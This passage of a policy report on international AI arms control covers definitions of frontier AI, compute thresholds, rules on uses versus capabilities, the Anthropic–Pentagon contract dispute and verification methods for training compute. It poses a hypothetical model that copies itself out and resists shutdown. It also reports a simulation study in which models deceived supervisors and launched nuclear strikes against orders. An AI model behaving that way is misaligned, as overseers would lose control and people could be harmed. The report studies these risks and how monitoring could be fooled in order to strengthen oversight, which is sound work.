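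States therefore had a description they could all accept, and a draft of it had already satisfied the treaty's supporters. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the version then under discussion "workable and principled". But states objected to other parts of the text instead. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report, which lost its references to design and development and to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. In November Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

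This is evidence against the view that the talks stalled because they lacked a definition, but it doesn't refute it. Governments could agree on the wording partly because it wasn't binding. Turkey, for example, joined the consensus but stated for the record that the characterisation was merely descriptive and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The old arguments would probably return in negotiations on an actual treaty. The dispute over definitions seems to have delayed the talks by years, and ending it does not seem to have changed what the opponents wanted.

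### Four ways to define frontier AI

People who draft rules for advanced AI have mostly defined it by the compute used in training, what the model can do in tests, the size of the developer, or a word such as "superintelligence". Three kinds of model are useful for testing these definitions: small models trained on the answers of much larger ones (distilled models), models improved after their main training, and large scientific models that do only one thing, such as forecasting weather or predicting the shapes of proteins.

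| Definition | Small distilled model | Model improved after training | Large narrow scientific model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Usually missed | Further training counts; better tools and longer reasoning do not | Caught by a bare number; exempt if the rule covers only general-purpose models |
| Tested capabilities | Caught if someone tests it | Caught if someone tests it again | Caught only if the tests suit its field |
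| Developer size | Missed if a small company makes it | Missed if an outsider makes the improvement | Depends on who built it |
| "Superintelligence" | Missed | Missed until the improvement is enormous | Missed, because it is not general |

Existing laws most often define advanced AI by the compute used to train it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so it exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

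Compute is attractive mainly because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, so a rule can apply before the model exists. Inspectors might also be able to monitor it. But compute measures the effort that goes into a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, can pass on much of the stronger model's skill while keeping training compute well below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per adjustable setting for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 8 billion settings and 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 7 × 10^23 operations, one fourteenth of the threshold, and distillation adds little to that. Under the preamble to the AI Act, the compute used to generate the answers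 counts towards the total, but the compute that trained the stronger model apparently does not.

Some lawmakers have tried to close this gap. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled copies of frontier models, but only those that cost more than $5 million to make.

Both laws count at least some of the additional training when someone improves a model later. Neither counts operations when a user connects the model to better tools or lets it reason longer about each question, though these changes can improve its performance considerably.

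A treaty that relied on a single threshold for training compute would misclassify some scientific models. It would cover a very large weather model, which is harmless, and miss a smaller model trained on the genomes of viruses, which might not be. The European and Californian rules avoid the first mistake by covering only general-purpose models, but that exempts the virus model too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

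Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, and it resembles the weapons group's decision to base its definition on capability. It also has the same drawback, because capability is hard to see from outside. Tests come after training, by which time someone may already have stolen the model. The results depend on how hard the testers try, and a model that fails a task in March may pass in June with better tools. Governments would also have to agree on the tests, some of which they could not publish without helping people build weapons.

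The AI Act combines the two approaches. Its legal test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to meet this test, but its developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Developer size is a useful supplementary criterion in domestic law. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares universities and start-ups. Developer revenue would be a poor basis for a treaty definition because military laboratories have no revenue.

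"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Like China's five criteria for banned weapons, this legal category describes something so extreme that a government can agree to prohibit it without giving up anything it has. AI poses a further problem because a developer might learn that a model qualifies only after building it.

### Whether vagueness helps

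The United States and China have adopted this last term. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They apparently did not agree on a definition. The term covers every chatbot if it simply replaces "artificial intelligence", but in its usual sense it may cover no released system.

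Diplomats often find this kind of vagueness useful. In May the same two governments had endorsed "strategic stability" in Beijing. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the phrase "a mutually useful ambiguity". Each side could present it at home in its own way.

How much harm the term's vagueness does depends on what the term is for. The September summit also produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which can work without a definition because either side can call about anything that worries it. But if two governments promise not to build "super intelligence" and one later accuses the other of building it, the accused can reply that its model isn't super intelligence, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Governments can start talking with a vague term, but they have to replace it before they can hold each other to a limit.

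### Numbers that someone can update

Supporters of compute thresholds reasonably hope to avoid a long argument over words. Negotiators who disagree about a number can meet in the middle, which is much harder with a word like "lethal". CCW negotiators have agreed on numbers before. The convention's 1996 rules on landmines require anti-personnel mines to be as easy to detect as eight grams of iron.

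A numerical threshold doesn't end the argument about coverage, though. Delegates would still have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. A government that wanted to stall could spend years on these questions as easily as on the meaning of "identify".

The more common objection is that thresholds quickly become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3 × 10^24 in 2031, well under both of today's legal thresholds, so the law would miss dangerous models. Meanwhile, as chips got cheaper, more harmless models would exceed the thresholds and be regulated.

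The usual reply is to let a technical body change the number. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology develops, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting in 2027. Among treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best model. Its basic definition covers any toxic chemical that someone intends for a prohibited purpose, so it covers new poisons as soon as they are invented. Separate lists name the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely, and members can change those lists without renegotiating the treaty.

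An AI agreement could work in the same way, with a broad description of dangerous capabilities in the treaty and a compute threshold in an annex for deciding which models to examine first. But the chemical lists also show how slow such updates can be. Members first added to them in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect and more than a year after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury. AI thresholds would need changing every year or two. If the body responsible worked by consensus, any member could block a change, and a government whose developers had learned to stay just under the threshold would have a good reason to do so.

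## Rules on uses and rules on capabilities

Once negotiators have defined which machines an agreement covers, they still have to decide what it forbids. A use rule limits what people may do with a technology, while a capability rule limits what they may build or possess, whatever they intend to do with it. Most of humanitarian law consists of use rules. For example, an army may own artillery but may not aim it at civilians. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a capability rule, because its members may not make or stockpile the mines.

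Input rules limit access to the materials and tools needed to build something. Scharre and Lamberth arrange arms control measures by stage in a weapon's life, from denying countries the underlying technology, to bans and limits on numbers, to rules for use on the battlefield. Rules on AI can be arranged in the same order.

| Kind of rule | What it limits | Example from weapons | Possible example for AI |
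| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input rule | Access to materials and tools | Export controls on nuclear technology | Export controls on advanced chips |
| Capability rule | Building or possessing something | The 1997 mine ban | A ban on training models that could escape human control |
| Use rule | What people do with it | The 1925 ban on using poison gas in war | A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons |

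Some rules are hard to classify. A cap on training compute is formally an input rule, although its purpose is to limit capability. The 1995 laser protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but it doesn't forbid an army to make or store them. This gap has done little harm because a weapon designed to blind people has few other purposes, so an army that may not use it has little reason to buy it. But a government that promises not to use a frontier AI model for cyberattacks still has plenty of other reasons to own it.

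### Why dual-use technology leads to use rules

A capability rule on a dual-use technology takes away civilian benefits along with military ones, and it is hard to police. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) explains why, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Restraint is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell military applications from civilian ones and when the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy, and AI meets both conditions. Inspectors of such a technology have to look closely to learn anything, which also exposes things their hosts want to keep secret.

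Shaw and colleagues add that the threat from AI depends much less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions it may influence. If so, a rule about the model itself would miss most of the danger. Rules on use are also easier for governments to accept, because they don't have to give up anything they own. The Geneva text moved toward rules on use in September 2026, when it lost its references to design and development.

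Rules on uses leave the capability in place, so its owner can change how it is used overnight. In 1930 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before bringing the people on board to safety. This was nearly impossible in practice, because a submarine loses its main protection when it surfaces to give a warning, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. It already had the submarines and crews, so the change required only an order.

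Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. That is a problem for rules on how software is used, because a country can't retaliate for a violation it doesn't notice. It is much easier to see that a submarine has sunk a ship than that an intelligence agency has connected its message-translation model to a targeting system.

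### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines rules on uses with rules on capabilities. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but investigators from the treaty's enforcement body concluded that the Syrian air force dropped cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018. No government would accept a ban on chlorine, and a rule that covered only purpose-made poisons would miss it. The treaty therefore uses what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are "consistent with such purposes".

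The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Militaries may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't rely on their toxicity, such as in rocket fuel.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, recommends this approach for emerging technologies and describes it as a focus on use and intent. More precisely, the approach bans possession for certain purposes, so a state that holds sarin for war has broken the treaty even if it never uses any.

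Inspectors can't see intentions, so in practice they rely largely on the test of types and quantities. A country testing gas masks might need a few grams of sarin, but not a hundred tonnes. The treaty limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes.

Negotiators could try to write a similar rule for autonomous targeting. They would first have to replace toxicity with another dangerous property, and the Geneva group's description of the weapons already includes one.

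The list of permitted purposes would be much harder to write. Members of the chemical treaty gave up poisoning as a method of warfare, so the drafters didn't have to separate acceptable poison attacks from unacceptable ones. Armies have not given up autonomous targeting, and many governments want to keep at least their ships' defences against missiles. The list would have to permit some attacks and forbid others, for example by allowing weapons that strike missiles and radars but not weapons that target people. Project Ploughshares considers autonomous attacks on people a clear violation of existing law, but the Geneva talks have not reached that conclusion.

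The purpose of weapons would then have to be clear from their types and quantities. This could work for some hardware, since fifty thousand small drones with cameras and fragmentation charges don't look like a missile defence. But a munition that hunts radars and one that hunts trucks might have the same airframe and warhead and differ only in software. A general purpose criterion could support a ban on weapons built to hunt people, if the major powers wanted one, but it would help less with weapons that have several possible targets.

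For general-purpose AI, each step is harder:

- **The dangerous property.** Toxicity is one property, but a single model may be able to help with a pathogen, break into a computer network and act on its own, all while doing useful work.
- **The permitted purpose.** A batch of chlorine goes to one customer at a time. A model may serve millions of people at once, and its developer can truthfully name a permitted purpose for nearly all of them.
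- **The quantity.** One copy of a model is enough to make any number of others, so there is no equivalent of a suspiciously large stock.
- **The type.** This part looks more promising. A model that answers customers' questions about phone bills has no need for expert skill in designing viruses, and a rule could require developers to remove such skills or limit them to vetted laboratories.

A test of type could therefore reduce some kinds of misuse if developers can reliably remove a skill from a model. It would do little about a model that escapes its developers' control, because the criterion separates dangerous objects from harmless ones by what people intend, and those developers may have had good intentions.

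### The case for limiting capabilities

The strongest reason for a capability rule is that some of the feared harms don't require a malicious user. Suppose a company trains a model to do scientific research, and the model learns aims that its developers neither intended nor detected. During internal testing, it copies itself to outside computers and tries to avoid being shut down. No one has used the model for a forbidden purpose, and a rule that applies at deployment would come too late for harms that begin during training or testing. A treaty could forbid developers to run dangerous models without proper containment, but they would have to know a model was dangerous before they ran it.

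Some experimental evidence suggests that models can cause harm without being told to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a study in which Xu and colleagues placed 12 language models in simulated high-stakes settings. Some models deceived their supervisors without being instructed to, and some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. These were simulations with models now well behind the frontier, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would behave this way in the real world. But they do show that a rule that applies only to users can miss part of the risk.

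Use rules can also add little where the harmful use is already illegal. States have banned biological weapons since the 1970s, and a terrorist who ignores that ban will also ignore a ban on using AI to make them. Limiting which models exist, or who can get them, might stop such a person.

The most serious objection to limiting capabilities is the loss of benefits. A model skilled enough to design a dangerous virus may also be able to design a vaccine, and people could die if that model is delayed. Governments would also lose power. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it.

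Supporters of capability rules can reply that a limit at the frontier leaves all existing models in place, so society would give up only future benefits. They can also make the limit conditional, letting developers go further once they show they can control the result. These points support a delay better than a permanent ban, and they do not address the concerns of a government that expects its rival to cheat.

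A second objection is that capability rules depend on thresholds, which misclassify some models and go out of date. Part of the problem is that no instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. By contrast, Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Errors would do less harm if crossing a threshold triggered only an examination, because a harmless model would then just undergo unnecessary tests. Developers could also test a model at intervals during training and stop if it showed worrying abilities, although a model might hide them.

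A further reason for doubt is that governments have mostly restrained technologies that at least one side already had. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) attributes this partly to secrecy, which keeps the leading state from judging how far behind its rivals are until the technology has begun to emerge. Secrecy may be less of an obstacle for AI, since rivals can test the models that companies sell within days of release, though not the models that companies keep to themselves. Waiting also has a drawback. Shaw and colleagues, despite their emphasis on the user, argue that restraint becomes much harder once developers have released a capability and nuclear planners or biologists have come to rely on it.

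Rules on uses seem suitable for things that governments and companies might deliberately do with AI, such as surveillance or automated attacks. For loss of control, even a crude limit on capability would be much better than a rule on uses.

### Military exemptions in AI law

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. The Act does cover a product that a firm sells to both an army and a hospital, and it covers a military system if the police start using it for ordinary law enforcement. A model that a defence ministry trains for itself and never puts on the market would probably be exempt.

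The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. It was the first legally binding treaty on AI. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. These exemptions probably made the treaty easier to conclude, since many governments would have resisted new duties for their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

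The preamble to the AI Act justifies the military exemption on the ground that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. But the Geneva talks meant to develop that law for autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. They are also narrower than the exemption, since they leave out software that recommends targets, plans strikes or searches intelligence files. Humanitarian law and human rights law still apply to these activities, but neither the AI Act nor the rules under discussion in Geneva cover them.

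Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that US forces used Claude, a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments and strike planning in their 2026 operations in Iran. If an officer approved each strike, the software was outside the Geneva definition. If a European army did the same with a purely military system, the AI Act would not apply either.

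### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no international rule in place, Anthropic tried to set its own limits by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

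In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated the demand in February 2026 and gave the company three days to comply. The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument, that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces operate, without a private company holding a veto. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions but refused to drop the two restrictions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work.

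The clause was a weak use rule even before the government rejected it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it through technical means or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep the promise.

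The dispute led to two court cases because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a proper chance to respond, and misapplied the procurement law it relied on. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

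The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader supply-chain law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the 2-1 opinion at length. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good motives make no difference. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. It also held that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

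Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned three major pro-government rulings since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in effect, but the one Judge Lin reviewed does not.

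Hiebert reports that the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI to replace Anthropic on the same day it blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's national security chief defended the deal by saying that the company supplies its models only through the cloud, so the Pentagon can't build them into a weapon. This technical limit is harder to ignore than a clause in a contract, and it would keep the models out of a drone that has to work without a data link. But it wouldn't stop the military from using a cloud model to choose targets and send them to a connected weapon, and it doesn't prevent surveillance, which can be done in the cloud.

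A supplier's restriction binds only that supplier's customers, who can switch to another supplier. By contrast, if the United States joined a treaty prohibiting certain autonomous weapons, using them would become unlawful, so a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses" would exclude them whichever company had signed it. The Pentagon's current directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but it doesn't ban them, and the department can rewrite it.

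## Verifying compliance through computing power

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so its contract depended on trust. Rival governments that signed an AI treaty would also have to rely on trust unless they could check on each other. Nobody has found a good way to do this for autonomous weapons, but researchers have proposed several for the training of very large AI models, mainly because training takes a great deal of physical equipment.

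### What a verification system has to do

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief on AI verification by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The brief describes verification as independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do, and whether they tested it properly.

Verification has to come early enough for other governments to respond to a violation. The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around how long a country would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. The equivalent time for AI is short, since a developer can train a frontier model in about three months. An inspector who came once a year might arrive after the developer had finished the model and copied it.

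Detection can be useful without being certain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that verification and enforcement should make a violation many times harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. Their catalogue of methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

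Verification must also protect secrets. Anyone who copies a trained model's files has the whole product, whereas an inspector can't copy a missile by looking at it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes the ideal scheme as one that shows one side that the other is complying while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. This requirement causes most of the technical difficulty, because inspectors would need few special devices if they could read all the code that a data centre runs.

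### Why a drone gives inspectors little to examine

A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, so an inspector who found the permitted version one day could not be sure it was still installed the next. Reading the code of one drone would also reveal little about the thousands of others in storage. A treaty could require each weapon to keep a sealed record of who approved each strike, but the army under suspicion would hold the records, and many drones are destroyed when they hit their targets.

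Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, their answers were "very limited" immediately and "limited" after five years. For rules on computing in data centres, they were "no" and "yes". Data centre rules were therefore, if anything, harder to verify in 2025, and their advantage depends on what governments could build. The estimates assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites, which would both make verification harder, but they also assume that governments make the effort.

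*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, gives a similar reason for concentrating on hardware: software spreads easily and evades monitoring. Fujimoto and Benz argue that inspectors have nothing for AI like the neutron readings used on Soviet missiles. This seems right for a drone's software, but less so for training a very large model, because that leaves physical traces.

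### The physical footprint of a training run

Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that each averages 40% of that speed.

1. One chip would need 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds.
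2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips.
4. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, together they draw about 45 megawatts.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, Scher (2025) compares the power use of one H100 to that of an average home. On that comparison, the training run uses as much electricity as 32,000 homes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a lower figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would bring the total down to 32 megawatts, still a large industrial load.

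The processor on a small drone might use 15 watts, so the electricity for the training run would power three million such processors. A small team can train a model to recognise tanks in pictures on a few ordinary graphics cards, so a weapons programme does not necessarily need a large data centre at any stage.

The footprint of a training run depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four draft agreements that would ban training outright above a specified level, and these levels differ by a factor of a thousand. The table applies the same assumptions to each level.

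| Training compute | Draft agreements with a ban at this level | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 operations | One | About 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10^25 operations | One | About 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 operations | None | About 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^27 operations | Two | About 320,000 | 450 MW |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts but are much less reliable for smaller ones. The figure comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the figure is roughly right, satellites could help police a ban at 10^27 operations but not one at 10^24. The strictest limits leave the largest margin of safety but are the hardest to check from outside, so a government that wanted such a limit would have to track the chips.

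Tracking AI chips is easier than it sounds because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories make the main component of almost all AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could count new chips as they left and track them to the data centres that install them.

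Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about thirty times as many as the example run needs, though the chips probably belong to many different owners.

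### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treat this as a problem of accounting. Developers would declare their large data centres and what they used them for, and inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

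1. Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
2. Did that computing comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Are there data centres that nobody declared?

A government that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle answer all four questions on its own, so using several would protect against the failure of one.

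| Layer | What is observed | Who or what observes it | What already works | What states must still build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | The code and data that each chip runs | The chip, which signs a record for inspectors | Basic versions in some current AI chips | Versions that a hostile state can't defeat |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | The underlying network technology | Taps for the fastest links, and ways to interpret the data |
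| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | Sensors, with trusted computers to analyse the readings | Laboratory tests | Tamper-proof sensors and the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Employees, who report to inspectors | Similar programmes in other fields | Safe channels for reporting |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Inspectors | Long use in other inspections | Agreed limits on the questions |
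| National intelligence | Sites, communications and purchases | Each government's own agencies | Existing agencies and methods | Ways to convince other countries of the findings |

The security features could reveal the most. When a chip starts up, it checks that its basic software is an approved version. That software can then record each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic.

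This approach is vulnerable because the government under inspection has the chip and can tamper with it. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security of chips from leading companies. If current chips prove too insecure, countries might have to replace them. Replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of this. Both governments can examine a simple device before anyone installs it, and technicians can fit some types to existing machines. Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues think they might take only several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect one version, a secure processor in a sealed box with the AI chip, to take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce. Baker and colleagues add that the most thorough network taps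 would require changes to the often proprietary hardware that connects the chips. The longer estimates seem more realistic, since the devices would have to withstand attack by a capable state.

Some of this work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. Inspectors would still have to compare these records with the developer's declaration, and the records don't help to find undeclared chips.

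### Repeating part of the work

To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat a small part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings used between one copy and the next. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training, and see whether they get nearly the same result.

Inspectors can detect false records by repeating a small sample of a run. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies the records of 5% of them. If inspectors repeat 60 segments at random, and a repeat always exposes a false record, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer might try to construct false records that repeating a segment would not expose, and inspectors would need further tests to catch these.

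The repeat requires access to the model and training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. The developer first hands over a short code calculated from its files. Any change to the files would change the code, so the developer can't later substitute a harmless version. The files then go into the data centre, which runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. Nobody has yet built such a facility, and both governments would have to trust its chips.

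Inspectors can rerun declared work to confirm that it took place, but this doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. They also have to add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. If too little capacity is left over for a prohibited training run, inspectors can be fairly confident that none took place. The comparison is imprecise because chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, and so do more work than the declared job strictly requires.

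### Measuring electricity

Sensors could help close this gap. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that inspectors could measure the power use of chips doing permitted work, then look for departures from that pattern. Inspectors would need to see the code while making the first recordings, but not afterwards.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on a single Nvidia H200 chip. He clamped a probe to its power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, ran one, or sat idle. He built a detection program using only recordings of the permitted activities, running a model and idling. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three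 seconds.

This is impressive, especially because earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, had done much worse against some disguises that were new to them. But Kimpson's operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector, as a government probably would. The detector can also miss hidden training, with no sign that it has failed, if the first recordings are incomplete or someone has corrupted them.

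False alarms could become a problem when monitoring many chips. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 32,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 3,600 an hour. They could reduce the number by combining readings from many chips, but someone would have to show that this still catches hidden training.

### Methods that need less new technology

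Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres now, count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. The catalogue rates a registry of chips and their owners as highly feasible within a year, but gives an estimate of two to four years for a system in which chips prove their location by answering signals from distant servers.

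*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates physical inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. The highest level of assurance, which would combine surprise inspections with continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

Another of Scher and Thiergart's more practical ideas is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Answering a text question takes only a small group of chips, and the groups hardly need to communicate. Engineers could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The restriction would also slow permitted work on images and video, and it would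 be less effective if developers learned to train models over slower connections.

The layers that rely on people are the quickest to set up. Training a frontier model has usually involved many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding staff at its partner Microsoft, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Any of them might report a violation or reveal one by accident in an interview. But a government could assign a prohibited project to a small, closely watched team. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

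### Why the checks get harder over time

As algorithms improve, a treaty would have to cover smaller and smaller training runs. Advances in distributed training also let chips in several places work as one system, which makes the size of any single building less informative. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the size limit for training runs falls. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones hold up better, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. But neither would cover chips hidden before the treaty began.

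Checks on training also do little to control a model that already exists, since a stolen copy could run in a data centre that no inspector visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the files of dangerous models in a few secure, closely monitored data centres. These measures would have to start before any copy leaked.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a given level of ability forever. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On this view, a system that worked for five years and then weakened could still be worth building, though the case for it is much weaker if the aim is a permanent ban.

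Countries also need a plan for responding when they detect a possible violation. The evidence will often be ambiguous, such as a power reading that doesn't match the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating steps, from a request for an explanation to closer inspections, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties. A treaty would have to settle most of this in advance, because a three-month training run leaves little time to argue about procedure.

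### Military uses of AI

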